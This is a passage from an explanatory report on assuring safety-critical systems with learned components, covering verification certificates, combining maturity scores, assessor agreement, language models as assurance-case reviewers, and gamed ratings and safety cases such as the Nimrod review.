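If each pedestrian counts as one input, 1% of the shuttle's pedestrians is five people a day, or about 1,800 a year. The team's limit of 1 in 10,000 allows about 18 a year. To meet the limit using this bound alone, the team would need certificates covering 99.99% of operation.

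Testing can help with the uncertified 1% of pedestrians. If tests on 300 of them find no failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in that group, and therefore below 1 in 10,000 overall. The shuttle would still have to pass about 30,000 people to meet those 300, as many as it would need without certificates, but staff would have to check only the 300.

Even 99% coverage is unachievable for camera images, because a new frame will almost never lie within 2/255 of a stored one. Certificates for stored images therefore cover almost none of what the camera will see. The bound is more useful for a network with only a few inputs, such as a simple surrogate. MathWorks describes a method for this kind of network from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker. Engineers divide the whole input space into regions and try to prove that the network's error stays below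 a threshold in each one, using smaller regions where necessary.

### Formal verification for aircraft maintenance

Collins has also worked with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on using such proofs as evidence for certification. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents the results. The company tried the methods on a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life (Collins Aerospace, 2023). With a good estimate, an airline can replace a part when it is worn instead of on a fixed schedule.

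Collins gave VNN-COMP three networks for this task and 62 properties to check. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Some of the properties limit how far the estimate may move when 2 to 16 of the inputs are off by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction as certain inputs change, or to stay within an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. In 2026, seven tools each proved 45 of the properties and refuted the other 17.

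Collins could put the 45 proofs in an assurance argument, and the agreement between seven tools makes a verifier bug less worrying. For each of the 17 failures, engineers have an actual input to examine. They might retrain the network, restrict the conditions in which airlines use it, or find that a property was stricter than maintenance requires.

The proofs would not be enough for certification, because most of the robustness and direction properties hold only around points picked at random from test data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that a model is stable and robust across its entire operational design domain, including edge cases, but that formal methods have so far given strong guarantees only for selected properties.

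## Combining levels into one rating

A robustness certificate may raise a detector's level for verification, but a manager choosing between two detectors would often prefer one rating for each. Oberkampf and colleagues note that a system may have several subsystems with six scores each, that a project may compare several designs, and that senior reviewers want a summary. They admit that the resulting pressure to condense the scores "can be irresistible".

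Maturity levels are ordinal, like places in a race, where the winner may have finished a second or an hour ahead. A manager who averages the levels has to assume how far apart they are.

### How labels decide an average

Suppose assessors grade two invented models on four elements.

| Element | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | 3 | 2 |
| Explainability | 3 | 2 |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 2 |
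| Data coverage | 0 | 2 |

With the four levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and 3, model A averages 2.25 and model B averages 2, so A leads. If the levels are numbered 0, 1, 5 and 6 instead, A averages 4.5 and B averages 5, so B leads. The criteria, the evidence and the order of the levels are the same in both cases.

If level 0 counts as 0, level 2 as s and level 3 as t, then A's average is 3t/4 and B's is s, so A leads only if level 2 is worth less than three quarters of level 3. Level 2 is worth two thirds of level 3 under the usual labels, which puts A ahead, and five sixths under the new ones, which puts B ahead. The written criteria don't determine which ratio is right.

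Labelling the levels 0, 1, 2, 3 also relies on an assumption, often a doubtful one, that the steps between them are equal, even if a manager might find these labels more natural than the others. A team that moves from single fixed inputs to a proper analysis of uncertainty may gain most of the benefit by level 2, while on another element the last step may matter most. NASA treats its labels as a convenience and lets each project change them, so two projects could follow the same standard and get different averages from the same evidence.

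Averages are safe for comparing two models if one model scores at least as high as the other on every element. Its average will then be at least as high whichever numbers are assigned to the levels, provided the numbers keep the levels in order. But in that case the manager could have compared the models from their element scores without calculating an average.

### Other rules for the same two models

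| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader | Can new labels change the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | A | Yes |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | B | No |
| Median | 3 | 2 | A | No |
| Profile without a total | 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | None | No |
| Gate at level 2 on every element | Fails on data coverage | Passes | B | No |
| Average with 40% of the weight on data coverage | 1.8 | 2 | B | Yes |

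The **minimum** suits a model that is only as good as its weakest element. It assumes that a 2 for explainability and a 2 for data coverage are equally good, since otherwise nobody could say which element is weakest. A manager who sees only the minimum cannot tell model A from a model with 0 on everything. A's team could also let its three strong elements drop to level 1 without changing the rating.

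The **median** is the middle score, and it relies on the same assumption that levels match across elements. It is a poor choice for safety because nearly half the elements can be at 0 without affecting it. In Oberkampf and colleagues' worked example, the median is 1 although two of the six elements are at 0. With an even number of elements, the two middle scores may also differ, and taking their mean brings back the problem of averaging labels.

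With a **profile**, the manager sees every level and has to weigh them personally. The usual picture is a spider chart, on which each element is a spoke and a line joins the scores. Hills et al. and NASA both use these charts. Readers are likely to compare the enclosed areas, though, and area depends on the labels just as an average does. Model A covers 9 units and model B covers 8, but with the labels 0, 1, 5 and 6, A covers 36 and B covers 50. The order of the spokes also matters. A model with two 3s and two 0s covers 4.5 units if the 3s are neighbours and none if they are opposite each other. A bar chart or table avoids the order problem.

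A **gate** is the level required for an element, and a model passes only if it meets every gate. If every gate is at the same level, the result is the same as using the minimum. But gates can differ between elements, so nobody has to decide whether a 2 on one element equals a 2 on another. Blattnig, Green and colleagues included required and achieved levels in an early NASA scale, described in *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations*. Pilch (2006), one of the Sandia model's developers, suggested expecting more rigour as tolerance for risk falls, from scoping studies up to decisions based on the simulation. Both models would pass a scoping study's gates of 1, 1, 1 and 0, but only B would pass if every gate were 2.

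Gates are only as good as the judgement of whoever sets them, and a "pass" or "fail" alone doesn't show the margin. A model that misses one gate by one level gets the same result as a model that misses every gate by three, so the manager needs to see the gaps as well as the result.

**Expert weights** let a manager say that data coverage matters more than explainability. They don't remove the dependence on labels. If experts give data coverage 30% of the weight and divide the rest equally, A leads by 2.1 to 2 under the usual labels and trails by 4.2 to 5 under the others. A weighted average also assumes that strength in one element makes up for weakness in another, so good explanations could compensate for missing data. (Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer methods for merging evidence start from probabilities or degrees of belief, not levels.)

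### What Sandia and NASA advise

Oberkampf and colleagues "strongly recommend" against combining scores. They call the six elements "apples and oranges", and compare averaging them to estimating a chain's strength from the average strength of its links. Because they expect managers to ask for a summary anyway, they suggest always reporting the minimum, average and maximum together.

In their example, a system has four subsystems and therefore 24 scores, which are summarized by their minimum, average and maximum: 0.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The minimum of 0.0 should prompt the manager to ask what is wrong. The full table shows that the first subsystem has a 0 for solution verification and the second has a 0 for both code verification and uncertainty. For models A and B, the three numbers would be 0, 2.25, 3 and 2, 2, 2. Reporting all three is much better than reporting only the average, though the average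 still depends on how the levels are numbered.

NASA initially required an overall score. Babula, Bertch and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that under the 2008 standard, a team had to report its scores on eight factors and give the lowest as the overall score. Early drafts had used a weighted average, but NASA's Engineering Management Board switched to the minimum during its final review, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

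Babula and colleagues tried the rule on a model of how the James Webb Space Telescope would vibrate in orbit, scoring it as they expected it to stand just before launch. Seven factors scored between 2.3 and 4, and the average of all eight was 2.9, but verification brought the overall score down to 1.3. The telescope's engineers used a commercial program and had not asked its vendor for the test records that level 2 required. The same program earned a 4 for use history because engineers had relied on it for many spacecraft. Babula and colleagues call this a "catch 22", since a vendor may refuse to release such records. The low score revealed a gap in the evidence, but a manager who saw only 1.3 could easily have mistaken a well-tested model for a poor one.

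Weights were also still used within the 2008 scores. For five of the factors, a team combined a score for evidence with a score for technical review, and the review could count for up to 30% of the result. A model that scored 0 because its evidence was insufficient could therefore reach 1.2 on a factor if its review scored 4, which is higher than the 1.0 given to a model that met the level 1 criteria for both.

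In the 2016 revision, NASA described the levels as "ordinal only" and said people should not do arithmetic with them. It added that levels are not meant for comparison between factors, except that 0 always means insufficient evidence and 4 the best possible assessment. This limit on comparison is a reason not to use the minimum as well as the average, because finding the lowest score requires comparing factors. The 2024 standard says that combining factors "should be avoided", whatever labels a project uses.

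In Appendix D of the 2026 handbook, NASA instead asks for a table or graph of the factor levels, with thresholds if the project has set them, a summary of the evidence, and the assessors' role in the modelling. The decision-maker then judges whether this is acceptable. The appendix still mentions an acceptable level for "overall credibility" but gives no formula for calculating it. According to the appendix, no model of a spacecraft can score above 3 for validation before the spacecraft's first mission, because level 4 requires results from the real system. A manager who compared overall scores could therefore penalise a spacecraft only because it had not yet flown.

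### The case for simple totals

A rough total can still help a manager who is responsible for sixty models and has time to examine ten. The manager uses it only to choose which models to review first, so a mistake delays a review instead of putting an unsafe model into service. Quanterion's *Interpreting the Resulting Score* is the guide to a tool that rates six areas of reliability work. It warns that no single number can represent how well a company develops reliable products, but likewise recommends the ratings as a "gross indicator" of weak areas.

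Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post mostly critical of such methods, accepts that simple linear scores can beat intuition, provided somebody checks their predictions against reality. Users of risk scores often fail to do this. The manager could do it by recording the totals and counting, a year later, how many models at each end of the list needed serious correction. If the low-scoring models had done no worse than the rest, the total would be useless even for sorting.

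The main danger of ordering the queue by total is that a model with a 0 can come later than a model without one. Model A has a 0 and B does not, but A would come later because its total is higher. The manager can avoid this by first pulling out every model that misses a gate, then using totals only to order the rest.

### The argument over risk matrices

Risk analysts have had a similar dispute. A risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity, and the colour of each cell gives the rating. Tony Cox argued in a 2008 article that these ratings can mislead. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant who defends matrices, lists Cox's objections fairly. Two very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one. By Cox's estimate, a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

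NASA's standard contains such a matrix, which combines decision consequence with model influence to help a project decide whether a model should follow the standard. NASA suggests, for example, counting any cost overrun above 15% of the budget as catastrophic. Overruns of 16% and 80% would then fall in the same column. This does little harm if both lead to full use of the standard, but the matrix could not help a manager decide which model to examine first.

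Risk matrices do worst when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a pattern that Eight to Late (2009) calls quite common. An invented matrix shows how matrices can do worse than chance under this pattern. It splits likelihood at 50% a year and loss at £500,000. A hazard is "low" if it is below both limits, "medium" if above only one, and "high" if above both.

| Hazard | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
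|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | £350,000 | £140,000 | Low |
| Y | 65% | £100,000 | £65,000 | Medium |

The matrix rates Y above X, although X's expected loss is more than twice as large. For both hazards, the likelihood (as a fraction) and the loss (in millions of pounds) add up to 0.75. If every hazard fits that pattern, each "medium" hazard has an expected loss below £125,000 and each "low" one has at least that much. The matrix would then rank every pair with different ratings in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

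Maturity totals probably have the same weakness. If good teams do well on everything, one of any two models will usually be better on nearly every element, and almost any total will rank them sensibly. But a team with a fixed budget may neglect one element to excel at another, which produces models like A, for which the choice of rule matters most.

Julian Talbot replies that matrices present complicated information concisely and produce timely results in a workshop. He also objects that Cox's article has a poor example consequence table and no proper descriptions of likelihood. Better descriptions would help people choose the right cell, but they would not fix the example above, where both hazards are already in the right cells.

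Another reply is to redesign the matrix. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the University of Cambridge, describes a version whose cells grow with the risk. The British government adopted this shape for its 2020 National Risk Register. In a study with members of the public, people who used the redesigned matrix still made many errors, answering 11 of 18 questions correctly. If each question was a choice between two risks, guessing would have given nine correct answers.

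### When the weak element is data coverage

Suppose model A is the shuttle's pedestrian detector, and all of its training clips and test images come from dry days. Its average of 2.25 counts the 0 for data coverage as just one of four element scores, but the poor coverage also undermines the 3 for uncertainty. Even if the team analysed the detector's errors thoroughly on dry-day images, that analysis is a poor guide to how often it will miss people on a wet night. Sandia's 2007 rules limit the uncertainty score when verification is weak. A scale for learned components could also limit it when data coverage is weak.

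Even a separate level for coverage can hide gaps. NASA defines the validated range as the region that encloses all the test points. That is often reasonable for a physics simulation but risky for a learned component. Testing the detector only at noon and midnight would put dusk inside the validated range, even though no test image was taken at dusk.

The right response also depends on which conditions are missing. The team could spend a month filming in the rain and at night, or the operator could run the shuttle only on dry days. The second plan would raise the coverage score without new clips, because the existing data would cover a larger share of a smaller operating range. To choose between the plans, the manager needs a list of conditions with the number of clips and test results for each, which an average of 2.25 or a minimum of 0 doesn't show.

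## Whether assessors agree

Every rule for combining levels takes the levels as given, but assessors may not agree on them. Suppose one assessor gives the shuttle detector's data a 2 for pedigree. Another gives it a 1, doubting that relabelling a sample of clips is enough to estimate all the uncertainties, as level 2 requires. If the threshold is 2, the detector passes or fails depending on who assesses it. El Emam (1998), in *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies*, raises the same concern about customers who use process scores to award contracts.

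### Cohen's kappa

Two assessors who guess will sometimes give the same answer, so the percentage of matching ratings makes agreement look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each pass 10 of 20 detectors and agree on 14, or 70%. If each had passed half at random, both would pass a given detector 25% of the time and both would fail it 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

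Kappa can be low even when assessors rarely differ. If each assessor passes 18 of the 20 detectors, chance agreement is 82%. If they give the same verdict on 18 detectors (90%), kappa is only 0.44.

For ordered levels, researchers often use a weighted version of kappa, which counts a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. One common form divides the average gap between the two assessors' levels by the average gap expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. Suppose two assessors use levels 0 to 3 equally often and agree on 60% of models. Ordinary kappa is 0.47, and the average gap expected by chance is 1.25 levels. If every disagreement is by one level, the average gap is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.68. If every disagreement is between 0 and 3, the average gap is 1.2 and weighted kappa is 0.04. These weights assume equal steps between levels, which is as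 doubtful here as in an average score. El Emam wrote in 1998 that nobody had yet devised a fully satisfactory weighting for software process ratings.

### Ratings in the SPICE trials

In the SPICE trials of the 1990s, researchers tested a draft international standard for grading software processes. Its scale of 0 to 5 is like the Capability Maturity Model's with a level added, but assessors grade one process at a time, such as software design or peer review. They rate each practice as fully, largely, partially or not adequate. In the studies of agreement, assessors attended the same interviews, read the same documents, and gave their ratings before discussing them.

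El Emam, Briand and Smith, in *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, studied 15 processes at a British aircraft company, each rated by one assessor from the company and one from outside. The assessors agreed perfectly on four processes, but six failed a statistical test of whether kappa was above 0.4. For one of those six, the assessors gave the same rating 94% of the time. Nearly all the ratings were identical, so that failure may reflect how kappa works more than real disagreement.

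In each of three other processes, one assessor consistently gave lower ratings than the other. The company's assessor, a senior manager, gave the lower ratings on maintenance. The outside assessor gave the lower ratings on quality assurance, where the company's assessor defended the higher ones by citing inside information, some of which the interviewees had not mentioned. The last two processes showed no such pattern, and El Emam and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions, a confusing scale or too little evidence may have caused the disagreement.

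El Emam later pooled this study with three others, which gave 70 usable kappa values from 19 projects at seven European organisations. The median was 0.62, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.44 to 0.78. If all four ratings were equally common, a kappa of 0.62 would mean that two assessors gave the same rating about 72% of the time.

*The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments* (Simon, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) found good agreement using a later draft of the standard. Two outside assessors rated 40 process instances at the drug company Sanofi. Weighted kappa was between 0.60 and 0.86 on five attributes, and 0.70 for the resulting level. *Evaluating the interrater agreement of process capability rating* (1997) also reports generally high agreement, except on one practice. But the Sanofi result comes from a single pair of assessors, and its weighted values are not directly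 comparable with El Emam's unweighted ones.

All these figures probably overstate how well two separate assessments would agree, because both assessors heard every answer, including answers to questions that only one of them would have thought to ask.

For Sandia's maturity assessments, which also differed between teams, Hills and colleagues give no kappa or similar figure in their summary.

### Separate reviewers of the same safety case

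Reviewers of a safety case usually have to search for flaws instead of rating a fixed list of items. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues describe how two of them independently looked for faulty reasoning in three real safety cases. The cases covered flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe, managing European airspace as a whole, and storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. The overlap between the two reviewers' findings can be calculated from the published totals.

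| Safety case | Flaws found by reviewer A | By reviewer B | By both | In total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Waste storage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One faulty inference appears 15 times in the aircraft-separation case. Reviewer B flagged every instance, while reviewer A flagged the first few and then ignored the rest. If these instances count as a single flaw, the case has 15 distinct flaws, and this is the only one that both reviewers flagged.

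The reviewers disagreed mostly because each had overlooked flaws that the other found. When they compared notes, they withdrew only one of their 46 separate comments. Some of the flaws were serious. For instance, both reviewers noticed that the whole-airspace arguments did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the whole-airspace case, B found four of A's ten flaws, or 40%. If B's eight flaws were also 40% of all the flaws there, the total is about 20. The two reviewers found 14 between them, so about six remain undiscovered. This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are hard for both reviewers to find, the true number is higher.

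The study is small, and Greenwell and colleagues used two reviewers to find more flaws, not to measure agreement. Reviewer A also had more experience with logic than the other reviewer. Neither reviewer needed expert knowledge of aviation or nuclear waste, so the study does not show how often specialists would agree on technical weaknesses.

Reviewers can disagree even when they have fixed items to rate. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed earlier ratings of 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written to challenge safety cases for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two people scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what flaw it described, where the flaw was and why it mattered. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. It was lowest for why the cruise-control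 flaws mattered, where the reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Both gave mostly 2s, so they would have agreed on 57% by chance.

### Language models as reviewers

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier, built on the older language model BERT, to score defeaters automatically. They report that it improved agreement by about 40%, but they measured this mainly on defeaters the two people had disagreed on, which made improvement easy. On the question of why the cruise-control flaws mattered, the two people's kappa for these defeaters was −0.50. The classifier's kappa was −0.09 with one person and 0.10 with the other. The classifier gave a 2 to 40 of the 42 defeaters, and a program that gave a 2 to all of them would have a kappa of exactly 0 with both people.

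In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to review four whole assurance cases, including one for predicting trajectories in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The models rated each case from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect) on four criteria. Their average ratings were fairly similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but a version of kappa for several raters was between −0.16 and 0.15. This version counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, which is harsh on a five-point scale.

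The models found real problems. For example, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that nothing supported the claim that an infusion pump was protected against giving an overdose. But all four sometimes made things up, such as parts of an argument that did not exist. The one person who graded all the reviews found them much more informative when the models had more detailed instructions, but agreement between the models stayed close to zero. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better.

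Graydon and Lehman, two NASA engineers, are sceptical of using language models to write or challenge assurance arguments. Their paper *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) surveyed 14 works on the subject. Eight described a test of how well this works, but in their view none demonstrated that it does. Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. The examples were small and came from papers that the models might have seen in training. In one such test, a model completely identified more than half of the known defeaters, but this doesn't show how well it would do on a new system.

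### Agreeing on the wrong answer

The SPICE median of 0.62 and the overlap of 4 flaws in 29 do not show that scales are more reliable than arguments, because SPICE assessors answered the same list of questions, while Greenwell's reviewers had to decide for themselves what to question. Kappa cannot be calculated for an open search like theirs, because nobody can count all the places where both reviewers were right to find nothing.

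Assessors can also agree and be wrong. Two might both give the shuttle's detector a 2 for validation when it should have scored 0, because neither noticed that the box rule doesn't account for missed pedestrians. The written criteria make this more likely if they direct both assessors to the same test results and neither looks further.

When two reviewers of a safety case find different flaws, the team can fix them all. Disagreement is therefore a reason to have a second reviewer, and a sign that a single reviewer may miss flaws. In the two airspace cases, each reviewer missed between 29% and 48% of the flaws that the pair found together.

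A manager also needs to know whether two reviewers would make the same decision. They might find different flaws and both reject the case, or find the same flaw and disagree about whether it matters. Greenwell and colleagues did not ask the two reviewers for a decision, but both considered the waste-storage case the most convincing of the three.

### What raises agreement and what it costs

Assessors can make vague criteria more specific. At Sanofi, Simon and colleagues found parts of the draft standard too vague, so they added seven practices under "deliver and install software", such as checking the delivery before installation. For the shuttle, "tests on at least 500 pedestrians at night in the rain" would leave less room for opinion than NASA's "a significant part of the range". But somebody has to write and update such criteria, and an easily checked number can still be the wrong one,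 since a test on 500 people in light clothing would meet this criterion.

Using fewer levels sometimes improves agreement between assessors. Merging ratings raised it on eight of the aircraft company's 15 processes, but mostly lowered it at Sanofi. A coarser scale also hides progress that a manager might want to see.

Training and experience probably matter too. The aircraft company's own assessors took a five-day course the week before, but six processes still failed the test. The Sanofi assessors had already rated about 240 process instances between them, which may help explain their better results. Using only outsiders removed one source of bias but also excluded insiders' knowledge.

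Hills and colleagues trained a pool of experts at Sandia and rewrote the criteria. They also recommended that customers, analysts, developers and experimentalists carry out each assessment with one of these experts. This takes many people's time, and a single agreed score can hide a disagreement that the decision-maker should know about. Simon and colleagues expect to recover some of that time, because assessors who already agree reach consensus faster.

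Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 safety-case fallacies, in eight groups, for engineers with no training in logic. Graydon and Lehman suggest that checklists of common defeaters might help people as much as a language model would. Reviewers who use the same checklist would probably find more flaws in common, but they might also stop looking for flaws that aren't on it. If they did, a large overlap between their findings would be poor evidence that few flaws remain.

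Finally, an assessor can require the same evidence from every team, such as test results for each kind of weather. Assessors then have less reason to disagree about what a team has done, but small teams have to produce documents that their project may not need.

### Evidence on learned components

Almost none of this evidence concerns machine learning components. The SPICE trials covered conventional software, and Greenwell's reviewers read about air traffic and nuclear waste. The Apollo trajectory predictor comes closest, but its reviewers were language models. One defeater in Rohlinger's data challenges a "black box" machine learning system in the cruise control, but the two raters assessed the defeater, not the system.

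Researchers could get better evidence by collecting the development records of 100 learned components and planting known faults in some of them, such as a requirement that ignores missed pedestrians or test clips that engineers had already used for tuning. Two assessors would grade each component on a maturity scale, and two other people would review a short safety argument based on the same records. All four would work separately and conduct their own interviews.

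The researchers would measure agreement on the levels with weighted kappa and on the pass or fail decisions with ordinary kappa. They would also record how many planted faults each person found, how many each pair found together, and how long the work took. Additional reviewers could use a current language model, because supervising its output is a different task from reviewing an argument unaided, as Graydon and Lehman point out.

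A much smaller study would leave the level of agreement uncertain. With 30 components, about half of which pass, a measured kappa of 0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. With 100 components, the interval would be about 0.44 to 0.76, still nearly as wide as the range of the middle half of the SPICE results.

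## Scores and safety cases written to pass

Two assessors may agree that a detector deserves a 3 because its team wrote exactly the documents that a 3 requires. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. A high level for data pedigree is a fair sign of careful work when nothing depends on it, but once a contract does, some teams will look for ways to get the level without doing the work.

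On a maturity scale, teams can start with whichever level is easiest to raise. The shuttle detector's data scored 2 because nobody knows who labelled a quarter of the clips. The team could delete those clips in an afternoon and claim a 3. If they included most of the clips of people with umbrellas, the score would go up while the detector got worse. Teams can also write a document that a criterion requires, such as a procedure for identifying the most important data, and never use it.

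People writing a safety case are tempted to start from the claim that the detector is safe and collect evidence that supports it, and they have little reason to look for anything else. In a paper on presenting assurance arguments, BlackBerry QNX warns that an analyst using GSN "sets out to find an argument" that the system is safe.

### Bought and inflated software ratings

The Capability Maturity Model's five levels became a target because customers used them to choose suppliers. By 2004, many US government agencies required bidders to have at least level 3, and companies that hired offshore programmers often wanted level 5. *Bursting the CMM Hype* (Koch, 2004), a magazine investigation based on interviews with appraisers and customers, reports that getting from level 1 to level 5 took seven years on average.

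One appraiser told Koch about a meeting some ten years earlier with an executive who wanted to bid for defence contracts. The executive's software division was clearly at Level 1. "How much for a Level 2?" the executive asked. The appraiser walked out, but a colleague stayed, and the company got its rating.

Exaggeration was probably more common than bribery. An assessment usually covered 10% to 30% of a company's projects, yet every services company that Koch interviewed claimed its level for the whole company. Levels never expired, even if the company doubled in size. The Software Engineering Institute would not tell customers which companies had passed an assessment. In 2003, an offshore supplier deceived a Chicago company by claiming a level 4 rating that no appraiser had given it. Route Fifty's *Maintain control* (2002) compared such claims to those of 1960s hi-fi makers, who could advertise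 a 25-watt amplifier as having 150 watts of "peak music power".

The institute tried to make cheating harder. A former Westinghouse manager told Koch that the original questionnaire was "easy to cram for". In 1991 the institute added trained appraisers who interviewed developers in confidence, and the same manager found a good appraiser impossible to fool. Some companies responded by coaching their developers. One appraiser countered this by naming each interviewee just before the interview, and concluded that the company would have earned its level without any coaching. For the model's successor, the institute began to review every appraisal and required appraisers to state which projects they had covered, but companies did not have to publish that statement.

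Koch also cites a study in which Reasoning, a code-inspection company, compared 89 applications. On average, code from companies that claimed a maturity level had as many defects as code from companies that didn't, and those claiming level 5 had the highest defect rate. After a round of repairs, only the code from companies that claimed a level improved. Harter and colleagues had found that quality rose with maturity inside a single firm. The difference may be due to Goodhart's law, since Reasoning relied on self-reported levels. But companies at level 5 may also have taken on harder projects.

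### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team produced the Nimrod's safety case between April 2001 and March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident.

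Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's executive summary. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot-air pipe, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

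Baber, who had led a ministry project team, later said that an explosion in that part of the aircraft had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher, which would have led to action (reported by Army Technology). The safety case therefore failed partly because it contained a wrong score.

Haddon-Cave called the work a paperwork exercise because the people doing it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", having flown for 30 years. They had a warning in November 2004, four months before they finished, when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. They also left out the people who knew the aircraft best. Haddon-Cave recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few there knew it existed.

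Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents to justify their invoices and achieve what he calls a "thud factor". Auditors paid more attention to how a safety case had been produced than to whether it was right. He still considers safety cases "invaluable", but recommended renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter and giving operators and maintainers a major role in writing them.

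### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), thinks the method itself encourages such failures. As Hawkins summarises the criticism, people who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence for that conclusion and tend to ignore evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In testimony that appears in the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson also warned of a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time arguing that a system is safe and too little time making it safe.

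Ladkin's *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) breaks confirmation bias into steps: you believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world as if it were true, and end up believing it more. The Nimrod's engineers believed it was safe and kept it flying, and each uneventful flight seemed to confirm the belief.

Leveson has also written that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because governments imposed them on industries that were already dangerous.

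She also worries that a regulator who reads a persuasive safety case may adopt its authors' way of thinking instead of challenging it. Safety engineers debated this in a mailing-list thread, *NYTimes* (2014). Ladkin asked why aviation's designated reviewers, who are often employees of the manufacturer, do not have the same problem "in spades". A practitioner in the thread agreed that the bias was real but thought it affected every kind of regulation. A maturity assessor who expects good work from a famous laboratory could also be too generous. Even so, safety-case authors have a conclusion to defend from the start, the top claim, whereas an assessor can begin without one.

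### Do the remedies work?

Hawkins accepts that current practice is often poor and proposes a change to how people write safety cases. Writers would add one level of claims at a time, look for reasons why those claims might be false, and deal with these challenges before adding the next level. For an infusion pump, they might first divide the top claim into claims about too much insulin, too little insulin and infection, then ask whether that list of hazards is complete before going further. They would also keep the argument about risk separate from supporting material such as staff qualifications, so that reviewers can find the hazards.

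Independent assessment is another remedy, but it helps only if the reviewer reads the safety case and is willing to reject it. Having an independent adviser was not enough for the Nimrod. The two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study found serious flaws in real safety cases, though nobody knows whether their findings prevented an accident.

Safety performance indicators can contradict a safety case whatever its authors believe, but people can game them, as they can other measures. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) gives the example of companies that measure progress by how seldom a self-driving car's safety mechanisms have to step in. Their staff are then under pressure to report fewer of these events. The shuttle's staff could likewise label an awkward gap in detection as a scanner error. The operator could reduce this risk by having people outside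 the development team label the videos.

Little evidence shows that any of these remedies makes systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report finding almost no research on whether safety cases work, and they call the evidence for their value "poor". This admission is notable because all three work at York, where GSN originated. The main study relied on published literature and on interviews in which people assessed their own practices. *Safety Cases* points out that most other safety activities have not been properly tested either, partly because few companies would pay to assure the same system twice.

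### Recurring flaws in autonomy arguments

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation Paper*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) listed mistakes from the safety cases they had seen, mainly for autonomous road vehicles. Koopman also published the list in instalments on his blog. The shuttle examples below are invented.

| Flaw | How it might appear in the shuttle's safety case |
|---|---|
| Relying on a record from different conditions | The detector has worked for years on motorways, where it met few pedestrians. |
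| Discounting failures | An attendant brakes for someone the detector missed and doesn't report it. |
| Treating a change as small | The team retrains the detector on 200 new images and keeps the old test results. |
| Trusting a brand | The team accepts a laser scanner because its maker has a good name. |
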